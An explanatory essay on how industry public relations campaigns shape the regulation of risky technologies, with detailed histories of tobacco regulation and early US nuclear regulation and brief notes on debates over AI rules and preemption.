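# Industry public relations campaigns and the regulation of risky technologies: tobacco, nuclear power, biotechnology and AI

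## What industry persuasion campaigns are and how their effects can be shown

An industry persuasion campaign is an organised, paid effort by companies to change what the public, experts or officials believe about a technology or a rule. A notorious example began in 1954, when the American tobacco industry paid hundreds of newspapers to print a "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which the companies declared that the public's health was their chief concern and promised reforms. *The perils of ignoring history* (2009), a comparison of the tobacco and food industries, describes what followed as decades of deceit that led to millions of deaths. Nuclear power companies, makers of genetically modified crops and, most recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have also campaigned while governments debated safety rules for their products.

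Few people doubt that such campaigns take place, but their effects are harder to establish. When a rule is delayed, weakened or never adopted, the companies' spending may or may not be the reason. The definition covers honest campaigns as well as dishonest ones, so it includes an accurate leaflet on reactor safety as well as a false claim about smoking. Manufactured doubt is a narrower term for deliberately exaggerating scientific uncertainty to delay action.

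### Campaigning, lobbying, donating and advertising

Lobbying is direct contact with officials to influence a law or rule, as distinct from messages aimed at the public. US law draws much the same line. The U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page shows that the Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbying contact as a communication on a client's behalf to a senior federal official, or to a member or employee of Congress, about matters such as a bill, a regulation or an appointment. The Act excludes speeches, articles, anything in the mass media, testimony to congressional committees and written comments on proposed rules. A study counts as lobbying activity if the company intends it for a meeting with officials, but not if it is intended for the newspapers. Official lobbying totals therefore miss much of what companies spend on persuasion.

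Campaign donations are meant to influence who holds office. In the United States, much of this money goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Some goes through dark money groups, nonprofits that spend on politics without having to name their donors. Product advertising is meant to increase sales, but the line between it and public relations is blurred, because an advertisement for a "safer" cigarette both sells a brand and eases fears about smoking.

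Companies usually combine these methods. Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Political Activity*, reviewed 35 studies of the tobacco, alcohol, processed food and gambling industries and sorted the tactics into six strategies, including gaining access to policy-makers, using the courts and shaping evidence. In a typical sequence they describe, a company pays for research, publicises the findings through press releases and friendly experts, and then takes a summary to its meetings with policy-makers. Only the last step is lobbying. A front group, which looks independent but is funded or run by an industry, can carry out any of the steps.

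The review makes a good case that these industries use a common set of tactics, but it did not measure how often the tactics work. It also assumes that the products of all four industries it covers harm health, and it leaves open whether the same pattern fits power stations or software.

### Delay, reshaping, preemption and capture

Suppose a national safety agency plans to require an automatic shut-off switch on every portable heater from 2030, and the heater makers campaign against the plan.

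They might persuade the agency that the fire statistics need more study, so that the requirement starts in 2034. If it would have started in 2030 without the campaign, the campaign has caused a four-year **delay**.

The switch might instead become compulsory in 2030, but only for heaters above a power rating that few models reach. This would be **reshaping**, where the rule takes effect but industry pressure has changed its content, scope or enforcement.

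Now suppose one state already requires a fireproof casing as well as a switch, and the makers win a national law that bars states from requiring more than the switch. This is **preemption**, in which a higher level of government stops lower levels from making their own, often stricter, rules.

Finally, **regulatory capture** occurs when a regulator or lawmaker comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. An example would be the agency spending the next ten years granting every exemption the makers request and cancelling inspections they dislike, while the fires continue.

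US federal law can override, or preempt, state law either expressly or by implication (Adkins and Pepper, 2023, *Federal Preemption*). A Duke University guide (2022) distinguishes a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further, from a ceiling, which displaces state law altogether. It gives the federal medical privacy law as an example of a floor and a federal cigarette law as an example of a ceiling. Industries that fear strict state laws want ceilings. They can reasonably argue that one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty, and that it may be stricter than most states would have chosen.

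Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, has repeatedly turned away from the public interest. Anyone alleging capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the move. An agency that neglects heater fires out of incompetence has not been captured. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are the more common error. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In what they call weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off than with no rule.

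None of these terms settles whether the original rule was good. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that since the printing press, lawmakers have responded to new technologies with hasty statutes that suppress experiment and entrench large firms, and that the general law of fraud and injury is usually enough. If that is right, some delay is beneficial. Dickinson also expects the biggest technology companies to shape the laws meant to restrain them, which is a reason to examine the content of new rules closely.

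### Why a late rule proves little

The fact that a rule came late after a campaign does not show that the campaign delayed it. The conclusion in the heater example depends on the condition "if it would otherwise have started in 2030", but nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign. Researchers have to estimate this course of events, which is called the counterfactual.

Regulators often take years to write rules. According to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, the federal workplace safety agency took between 15 months and 19 years to produce each of its standards from 1981 to 2010, averaging more than seven years. Experts and officials blamed extra procedure, shifting priorities and demanding review by the courts. The 19-year case concerned scaffolds, and a GAO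 director told Safety and Health Magazine's *A delayed process* that no document explained the delay. If scaffold makers had campaigned vigorously against the standard, a historian might have attributed the whole delay to their campaign.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook industry influence. Companies can demand more procedure and bring lawsuits, so attributing an outcome to procedure and court review does not rule out a role for industry.

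Other factors also affect how quickly governments regulate. An accident can push through within months a rule that had been shelved for years, and a change of government can shelve it again. The public may oppose a rule before any company spends money on a campaign. Scientific uncertainty is often partly real, so a careful regulator might have waited anyway. Companies also spend most when a strict rule looks likely, so heavy spending could appear alongside strict rules in a simple tally and look useless or even counterproductive.

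The largest study of Washington lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), found little apparent link between money and results. Across 98 issues, 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than five percent of the difference between success and failure. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years, according to UNC Endeavors. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* attributes the weak effect of money to mixed coalitions, in which both sides of an issue usually included rich and poor groups.

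This finding offers only limited reassurance about safety rules. The study also found an enormous bias in favour of existing policy, and a company fighting a new safety rule is normally defending existing policy, so it wins if nothing changes. Industries may therefore often get their way even if most attempts at change fail, and the failure rate doesn't show whether their campaigns or inertia are responsible.

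*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes further difficulties. A group that seems to have lost may have prevented a worse outcome that its opponents were pushing for. A group may get undeserved credit when the public already shared its view. Researchers can also judge the same outcome differently. In one case, an oil shipping forum kept Europe from setting up a pollution compensation fund it opposed, but the researcher rated its influence low because it had affected only technical questions. Dür would have rated it high, which seems the better reading for anyone interested in reshaping, since technical provisions can decide who pays.

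### What a campaign might move, and the evidence each claim needs

A campaign can influence public belief, the political agenda, or the wording or timing of a rule. Success with one does not guarantee success with another. A company can win over the public and still lose the vote, or obtain the exemption it wanted without changing public opinion.

Showing that a campaign changed public belief requires comparing the opinions of people who saw its messages with those of similar people who did not. Polls taken before and after the campaign are not enough, because news coverage and the other side's advertising reach the same audience and can also change opinions.

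Influence on the agenda, meaning the set of problems that lawmakers take up at all, leaves less evidence. If a company talks a minister out of proposing a rule, there is no bill to study. Dür notes that the database of the European Commission's proposals omits every initiative that lobbying stopped before the Commission decided on it. Researchers have to rely on abandoned drafts, minutes, letters and the recollections of officials, who have reasons to deny that anyone influenced them.

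The natural way to trace a campaign's effect on the wording of regulation is to compare successive drafts with what companies asked for. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 written comments that outsiders sent to US agencies in 40 federal consultations about AI. At equal length, comments from businesses cited less evidence than those from universities, governments and civil society groups, which counts against the idea that companies swamp regulators with technical material through public comments. The study did not cover private meetings. It also cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text, so an agency that mentions a company's comment has not necessarily acted on it.

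The hardest claim to support is that a campaign delayed a rule, because it requires an estimate of when the rule would otherwise have come. A researcher can look for places that had the same hazard and the same science but a weaker campaign, or check whether an official timetable was pushed back just after companies intervened, and for reasons they had given.

### Kinds of evidence

Internal records, such as the memos that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release, show what companies intended and did, but not whether their campaigns worked. In an 1892 letter, for example, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking to abolish the new commission that regulated railroads. The wise course, he wrote, was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Scholars quoted the line for decades as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out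 that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

Statistical studies show associations, such as the funding effect (the tendency of company-funded studies to reach conclusions that favour the company), but they cannot by themselves exclude other explanations. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that every regulation shifts income to somebody, so a search for winners is almost bound to find some.

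Experiments and votes show how campaigns affect opinion. Experimenters can randomly assign who sees a message, but usually in an artificial setting and over a short time. A ballot measure, a proposed law put directly to voters, shows how people voted after a real campaign, but other concerns also influence their votes. Neither method shows what a legislature would have done without the campaign.

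Researchers can compare countries to test explanations of when governments regulate. If an industry campaigned equally hard in two countries and only one regulated late, the campaign alone cannot explain the difference. Because countries differ in many ways, these comparisons are better for ruling out explanations than for confirming one.

Combining methods helps because they err in different directions. Dür judges that tracing influence step by step tends to understate it, since some steps leave no record, while comparing what a group wanted with the outcome tends to overstate it.

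The available evidence differs from industry to industry. Lawsuits eventually opened the tobacco companies' files, but no comparable archive exists for the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that these companies hold the fullest information about their models' risks. The United States has not settled who should regulate them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability without creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In June a bipartisan House proposal offered a federal framework that would temporarily limit some state rules, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026).

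The table lists the harms that critics and regulators feared. Scientists have established that smoking is harmful, but many of the harms feared from modified crops and AI remain in dispute.

| Industry | Feared harm | Main regulators | Decades of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Cancer, heart disease, addiction | US: Federal Trade Commission, Food and Drug Administration (since 2009), states and cities. Elsewhere: mainly health ministries | 1950s to the present |
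| Nuclear power | Reactor accidents, radiation, long-lived waste | US: Atomic Energy Commission until 1975, then Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Elsewhere: national nuclear safety authorities | 1950s to the present, sharpest in the 1970s and 1980s |
| Biotechnology | Unsafe food, spread of altered genes to other plants, escape of laboratory organisms | US: Food and Drug Administration, Department of Agriculture, Environmental Protection Agency. EU: European Commission and member states, with advice from the European Food Safety Authority | 1970s to the present, sharpest over crops from the late 1990s |
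| AI | Fraud, discrimination, job losses, help with weapons and cyberattacks, loss of human control | US: states and existing federal agencies. EU: European Commission and national authorities | Late 2010s to the present |

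## Tobacco: company documents and court findings

Settlements with the states in 1998 and a federal ruling in 2006 required the cigarette companies to publish internal papers they had surrendered in lawsuits, so historians can study this campaign through the companies' own records. Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, report that the archive holds more than 14 million documents and that over 800 research publications have drawn on it. Judge Gladys Kessler wrote the federal ruling, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), and devoted much of its 1,742 pages to what the companies had known, said and hidden since 1953.

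### The campaign of 1953 and 1954

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published evidence of a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and a study in an American medical journal confirmed it in 1950. In November 1953 a statistical panel privately told the British health ministry that the association was firmly established and that smoking was probably the cause. That month Americans read that tar from cigarette smoke caused cancer in mice. Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, replied in TIME that nobody had yet proved that tobacco caused any person's lung cancer.

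In mid-December Hahn gathered the heads of all but one of the big cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York. (Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to 14 December, PBS's *A Council of War* to the 15th.) The executives hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, whose staff wrote of "a serious problem of public relations" in a Christmas Eve memo. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024), the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded the executives that paying for science would serve them better than shunning it, because grants would amplify the sceptics and keep the controversy alive.

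The "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" followed on 4 January 1954. According to the archived account *Jan. 4, 1954*, it ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached some 43 million people. The companies acknowledged the mouse experiments but did not regard them as conclusive. They said that the authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They also promised to fund research jointly through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist of national repute would direct the research, with advisers who had no stake in cigarettes.

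Much of what the tobacco companies said about the science was defensible at the time. Judge Kessler found that scientists had reached no consensus between 1953 and 1964, although the evidence kept growing. The companies' promises to support independent research and publish the results were harder to defend. Hill and Knowlton ran the research committee on the industry's behalf, according to Tobacco Tactics, and PBS describes the committee's purpose as repeatedly promoting the idea that nobody had proved smoking harmful. When the government sued, its lawyers listed 148 mailings and broadcasts as acts of racketeering. They put the Frank Statement first, on the ground that the companies had made these promises falsely.

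Sugar companies had already founded an industry research body in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that body's scientific director, Robert Hockett, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) argues that sugar companies invented many of the methods that historians credit to tobacco.

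### What company scientists had concluded

In January 1954 the companies knew little more than the published science showed. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the cancer literature in February 1953 and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. His conclusion fell short of proof and could be read as consistent with the Frank Statement.

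Over the next decade, the industry's public statements diverged from its internal documents. Three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories in 1958 and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962 another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, described the evidence against cigarettes as overwhelming and the contrary evidence as scant. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Yet the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, had announced in 1961 that recent research weakened the case against smoking.

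Kessler's findings follow the same chronology. She dated the scientific consensus to the Surgeon General's 1964 report, but found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence internally before then and had jointly and falsely denied it since the 1950s.

### The racketeering case

The US government sued the companies in September 1999 under a law that Congress wrote to fight organised crime but that also allows civil suits. Kessler ruled in August 2006 that they had devised and carried out a scheme to defraud smokers, in most of the areas the government alleged. CNNMoney (2006) reported that she dated the conspiracy to the Plaza Hotel meeting. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

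Kessler found that, over about fifty years, the companies acted to maintain their public positions on disease, addiction and "low tar" cigarettes, to protect themselves from smokers' lawsuits, and to avoid regulation (finding 4034, reproduced in part in Blackstone Today, 2009). In a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, she also criticised their lawyers for devising policies for destroying documents and for hiding others behind baseless claims of legal privilege.

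These findings carry more weight than a historian's reading of the same papers, because the companies had every chance to contest them at trial. But the government had to prove only a scheme to deceive, not that any smoker or senator was deceived. Kessler did not have to decide whether a law would have passed sooner without the scheme.

The remedies were modest. Government lawyers had once asked for $130 billion for a programme to help smokers quit, but cut their total demand to $14.5 billion, a retreat that the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called controversial. Kessler held that an earlier appeal ruling allowed only measures against future fraud. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements admitting the deception. The companies appealed for years, and the statements ran only in 2017 and 2018, according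 to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. That delay of more than a decade is unusually easy to measure because the order had a date, but it came from litigation, not persuasion. Gannon, Bach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* that a company can lose in court and still profit from the time the case takes.

### The warning law of 1965

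The Surgeon General's committee began work in November 1962, after the Tobacco Institute had been allowed to object to candidates. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the members deliberated in strict secrecy and produced no minority report. They concluded in January 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, issued a rule within six months. It required every pack from January 1965, and every advertisement from July 1965, to state that smoking was dangerous to health and might cause death from cancer and other diseases. By then the companies had hired Earle Clements, a former senator from Kentucky, as their lobbyist. The FTC postponed its rule at the request of a House committee chairman, and in July 1965 Congress replaced it with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act.

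The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from January 1966. It required no warning in advertisements, and it barred the FTC, the states and the cities from requiring one until July 1969. It also barred them from requiring any other health statement on packs.

The law reshaped, preempted and delayed the FTC's rule. It dropped the rule's mention of death and cancer and its entire requirement for advertisements. The pack warning came a year late. Print advertisements carried no compulsory warning until 1972, when the companies settled with the FTC, nearly seven years after the date in the original rule.

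Seven years is probably too high an estimate of the delay caused by industry pressure. The companies disputed the FTC's power to issue such a rule, and a lawsuit might have delayed or blocked it. Members of Congress from tobacco states had growers to protect and needed little persuading, while others resented an agency making law on its own. The companies could also make the usual argument for a single national label. Still, the official timetable slipped just after the companies intervened, and the replacement suited them.

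The campaign of doubt contributed to this result, though it is hard to say how much. The companies brought scientists to the hearings to dispute the Surgeon General's conclusion. According to the government's account in the racketeering case, Yeaman, one of the companies' lawyers, proposed in a letter of February 1966 that they resist Congress and the FTC by attacking the existing studies, telling regulators that the industry was speeding up its own research, and suppressing unfavourable information.

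### The end of broadcast advertising

The 1965 Act did not mention the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. John Banzhaf, a New York lawyer, complained to the FCC that stations ran cigarette commercials without presenting the other side. In 1967 the FCC agreed and ordered stations that carried the commercials to give significant time to the case against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell in each of the next three years.

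In February 1969, with the 1965 limits about to expire, the FCC proposed banning cigarette commercials. After defending their advertising for years, the companies told Congress that summer that they would voluntarily stop advertising on the air if it shielded them from antitrust law, since an agreement among competitors to stop advertising could have been illegal. Congress instead passed a ban that took effect on 2 January 1971, so broadcasters could still sell cigarette commercials during the New Year's Day football games.

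The companies had failed to keep their commercials, but the ban also removed the reason for the free anti-smoking messages, most of which soon stopped. Consumption per adult rose again from 1971 to 1973. The same law strengthened the pack warning and permanently barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that this clause also blocked some lawsuits by smokers who said advertisements should have warned them.

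The record better supports the claim that the companies reshaped regulation than the claim that they delayed it. The ban came within two years of the FCC's proposal, which is quick for a federal rule. Nobody can show that the companies expected the end of the anti-smoking messages to make up for the loss of television advertising. They did, however, get out of an advertising war that none of them could safely have left on its own.

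### The Food and Drug Administration and the law of 2009

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996. David Kessler (2004), who led the agency at the time and is not the judge of the same surname, later testified about its reasoning: nicotine is a drug, cigarettes are devices for delivering it, and the manufacturers intended it to affect the body. The companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never given the FDA this authority. The 1965 compromise helped the industry in a way nobody had planned, because the Court relied partly on separate tobacco laws, beginning with the 1965 Act, that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale.

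Congress finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009. Philip Morris, which sold about half of the country's cigarettes, had supported such legislation for most of the decade and had negotiated over the bill with a leading anti-smoking group. Its main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the market leader.

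Delay is easier to show here than for the earlier laws. The 2009 Act ordered the FDA to reissue its 1996 rule on sales and advertising to young people almost unchanged, so most of the text took effect about thirteen years late. The companies' lawsuit caused the delay, though their 1998 settlement with the states had already introduced some of the same advertising limits. The companies had again used litigation, and they won because five judges agreed with their reading of the law.

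The Act also shows signs of reshaping. It forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes outright or require the removal of all nicotine. It banned fruit and sweet flavours but left menthol, by far the best-selling flavour, to the agency, which proposed a ban in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in January 2025. But the Act also required larger warnings, returned some power over advertising to the states, and had the backing of most health organisations. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture at most. Neither a company's support for a law nor its rivals' opposition is good evidence of whether the law benefits the public.

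### What the public believed

In May 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute reviewed the campaign in a memo to the institute's president. In a passage that SourceWatch quotes from Kessler's findings, he wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a holding strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought the strategy had worked in the courts, where the companies had not lost a case, and had made possible an "orderly retreat" in politics, but that the industry's position with the public was getting worse.

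In 1954, Gallup found that 41 percent of Americans thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer. The figure was about 45 percent in 1958, roughly 70 percent by 1969 and more than 80 percent by 1981. The small rise in the first four years is what one would expect if the campaign were working, and the large rise after 1964 suggests that the Surgeon General's report outweighed it, but polls alone cannot confirm either inference.

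By 1969 most Americans accepted the link between smoking and cancer, yet Congress then barred the states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. This also weakens one popular explanation for the delays, that public confusion held lawmakers back.

### Lists of tactics and aims

Since the archive opened, researchers have tried to classify what the companies did. Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014), in *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, screened 1,754 articles and kept the 48 that gave verifiable evidence of industry attempts to influence marketing rules between 1990 and 2013. They sorted the attempts into six strategies and 18 tactics, and counted how often each appeared:

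| Strategy | Times found |
|---|---|
| Information (lobbying, commissioned research) | 44 |
| Building alliances and public support | 42 |
| Offering a substitute, such as a voluntary code | 32 |
| Legal action and preemption | 15 |
| Dividing or discrediting opponents | 2 |
| Financial inducements | 2 |

Savell and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are crude, since they depend on what scholars chose to study, and 40 percent of the articles concerned North America. They found preemption only in the United States. Their tally of the companies' arguments is more informative. It includes 32 warnings of unintended consequences and 30 legal objections, but only one claim that the health effects of smoking were unproven. The companies had shifted from disputing the harm to disputing the proposed rules, arguing in ten cases that the evidence did not show the rules would work.

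The Policy Dystopia Model builds on this review and an earlier one about tobacco taxes. Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore analysed 65 papers from the two and concluded that the industry tells one overarching story, in which a proposed rule will fail and bring smuggling, job losses and other disasters. Many voices tell it. A Philip Morris document of 1989 recommended speaking at times as the company, at times as independent scientists and businessmen, and finally "as the smoker". The model also ranks what the industry wants from a campaign:

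| Preferred outcome | Example from the archive research |
|---|---|
| Defeat | A US state tax rise passed one chamber and failed in the other after intense lobbying (1985) |
| Delay | Appeals to trade agreements put back large pack warnings in Canada by 11 months (1993) |
| Weakening | Amendments crippled a clean indoor air law in Florida (1990) |
| Foreclosing later rules | State laws stopped US cities from passing stronger ones (1980s and 1990s) |
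| Overturning | Lebanon suspended an advertising ban after Philip Morris lobbied ministers (1980) |
| Avoidance | Philip Morris ignored existing advertising bans in Czechoslovakia (1993) |

Companies first try to defeat a policy, and if they cannot, they try to delay or weaken it. Weakening corresponds to reshaping, and foreclosing includes preemption. Later researchers have used the model as a checklist. For instance, *Unpacking complexities surrounding tobacco control policy formulation and tobacco industry interference* (Zatoński, Bertscher and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a stalled South African bill. The model is a good guide to what to look for, but it does not estimate how often the industry gets what it wants, because scholars are more likely to write up a campaign that left a trail or caused a scandal.

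### Measuring a shift in the text

Costa, Gilmore and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying the influence of the tobacco industry on EU governance*, used software called Wordscores to test whether successive versions of the European Union's Tobacco Products Directive, revised between 2009 and 2014, moved towards the industry's language or that of health groups.

The method starts with texts whose position is known. Costa and colleagues gave eight tobacco industry documents a score of 0 and five health group documents a score of 1. Each word then gets a score from the company it keeps:

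S(w) = Σ P(r | w) × A(r)

Here A(r) is the score of reference text r, and P(r | w) is the probability that a reader who sees word w is reading text r, which the software calculates from how often w occurs in each text. For example, words with the root "health" made up 1.71 percent of the health groups' documents on average and 0.87 percent of the industry's. With one text on each side, the root would score 1.71 / (1.71 + 0.87), or about 0.66. A new document's score is the average of its word scores, with common words counting for more. Since everyone uses words like "product", raw scores bunch in the middle, and a final step spreads them out.

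The European Commission's 2010 consultation paper scored 0.52, its 2012 formal proposal 0.45, and the 2014 law 0.40 (margin of error 0.39 to 0.42). Before stretching, the scores fell only from 0.40 to 0.36. The policies changed in the same direction. The formal proposal no longer included plain packaging or limits on shop displays. Parliament and the member states then cut picture warnings from 75 to 65 percent of the pack, rejected a ban on slim cigarettes and delayed a menthol ban by five years.

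The list of dropped provisions is better evidence than the scores. Word counts cannot distinguish a law that adopts an industry argument from one that rebuts it, and a consultation paper and a statute differ in vocabulary for reasons unrelated to lobbying. One sign of this is that the root "econom" was more common in the final law than in the tobacco companies' documents. Costa and colleagues also concede that a proposal that starts out close to the health groups can only move away from them. They report only an association, though the timetable also slipped by over a year, and leaked Philip Morris papers listed pushing and delaying as the company's aims. The health commissioner lost his job in a scandal in October 2012, which may account for some of the delay.

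### Snowdon's objection

In *The Corporate Playbook* (2025), Christopher Snowdon argues that the literature on industry tactics proves very little. Snowdon works for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London that has taken donations from tobacco companies, but his argument should be judged on its merits. None of the 35 studies in the 2023 review by Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues had a control group, such as an industry with a harmless product, so nobody knows whether only industries with harmful products use these tactics.

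Snowdon adds that health campaigners use nearly all of these strategies too. The campaign for England's 2007 smoking ban lobbied ministers, commissioned research at speed, built a coalition with trade unions, tried to split pubs from the tobacco companies, raised the threat of lawsuits by employees, and pressed for a near-total ban instead of the partial one Labour had promised in 2005. Snowdon counts the last step as a form of policy substitution, which means the campaign used five of Savell's six strategies, all but financial inducement. A 2023 review of anti-tobacco campaigning acknowledged that every counterstrategy it found resembled one or two of the industry's. Snowdon also points out that if companies use the same methods whether they win or lose, the methods cannot explain the results.

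This last point seems right, and it applies to much of the research on corporate influence. But Snowdon exempts the 1950s campaign from the criticism, and accepts that the scandal lay in executives suppressing evidence and hiding what they knew. The best reply starts from that concession. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes a 1989 planning document which shows that a British tobacco company knew its voluntary agreements were ineffective and promoted them to head off binding rules. Other papers show that the real purpose of the industry's youth smoking prevention programmes was to fight regulation. What Savell and colleagues call policy substitution covers both a health group that offers a policy it believes in and a company that offers one it expects to fail, and only internal records can distinguish the two.

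Lobbying, coalitions and offers of self-regulation are therefore weak evidence that another industry is behaving as the tobacco industry did, whereas internal messages that contradict its public statements would be strong evidence.

### Gaps in the record

Even this archive is incomplete. The U.S. Department of Justice records that the court penalised Philip Morris in 2004 for destroying evidence, after eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had broken an order to preserve it. Companies still withhold other papers as privileged or as trade secrets. The surviving documents may therefore understate what executives knew. They may also exaggerate the campaigns' effects, since public relations staff had reason to tell their employers that the money was well spent.

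The surviving papers prove that companies knew of the evidence against cigarettes, meant to cast doubt on it and acted together to do so, but they cannot prove what officials would have done otherwise. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* traces how company scientists, lawyers and executives coordinated what they told an expert committee on less harmful tobacco products. It concludes that the written record alone cannot show that their presentations produced a particular outcome. For the same reason, the files cannot show how many years the 1954 campaign delayed regulation.

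## Nuclear power: archives and official inquiries

For twenty years, a single federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), promoted the American nuclear power industry, wrote its safety rules and licensed its plants, whereas the cigarette companies had to win over a government outside their business. Much of what is known about the AEC comes from its own files, through historians employed by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) criticize the AEC severely, though as NRC employees they could do so more easily than they could criticize the NRC. They call their findings on events after 1979 preliminary.

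### An agency with two duties

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 mostly to keep the United States ahead of Britain and the Soviet Union, and partly to meet a need for electricity. The Act opened nuclear technology to private companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation. The agency also continued to make weapons.

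Utilities hesitated because they knew that the first nuclear plants would cost far more than coal-fired ones, even though Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, predicted in 1954 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". At first, the government was persuading the industry, and it offered light regulation as an incentive. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

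The conflict between the two duties became public in 1956. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Strauss meanwhile told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking, although his staff had not finished reviewing the application. The AEC offered the panel's report to its congressional overseers only if they kept it confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which favours new reactors, gives the same account.

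The commissioners granted a "conditional" permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, said that waiting for firm assurances might delay "a very important program". The reactor later overheated and 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies melted, but no radiation escaped, according to Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*.

Walker and Wellock credit the AEC with basing its early rules on the best science available and never promising that accidents were impossible. But its officials more readily assumed that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors. The AEC played down scientific uncertainty so that construction could start, whereas the tobacco companies had exaggerated it to delay regulation.

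### WASH-740 and the limit on liability

Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry, but manufacturers and utilities thought this was too little. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that his company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government provided additional coverage.

That March the AEC published WASH-740, a study of the possible consequences of a severe accident. In its worst case, a reactor about thirty miles from a large city would release half of its radioactive material, killing 3,400 people, injuring 43,000 and causing $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society, the AEC used a poll of experts to estimate the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude"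 of that probability.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957. Under the Act, the government would provide $500 million on top of $60 million in private insurance, and the owners' liability was capped at the total of $560 million, although Congress could vote more money. The total was about a twelfth of the property damage in the worst case. Senator Clinton Anderson had chosen the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid an unlimited government commitment to the industry.

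The Act promoted the industry by limiting its liability, but it also made safety regulation more open. Anderson, still angry about the Detroit reactor, attached amendments that established the safety panel in law, made its reports on licences public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them to save the insurance.

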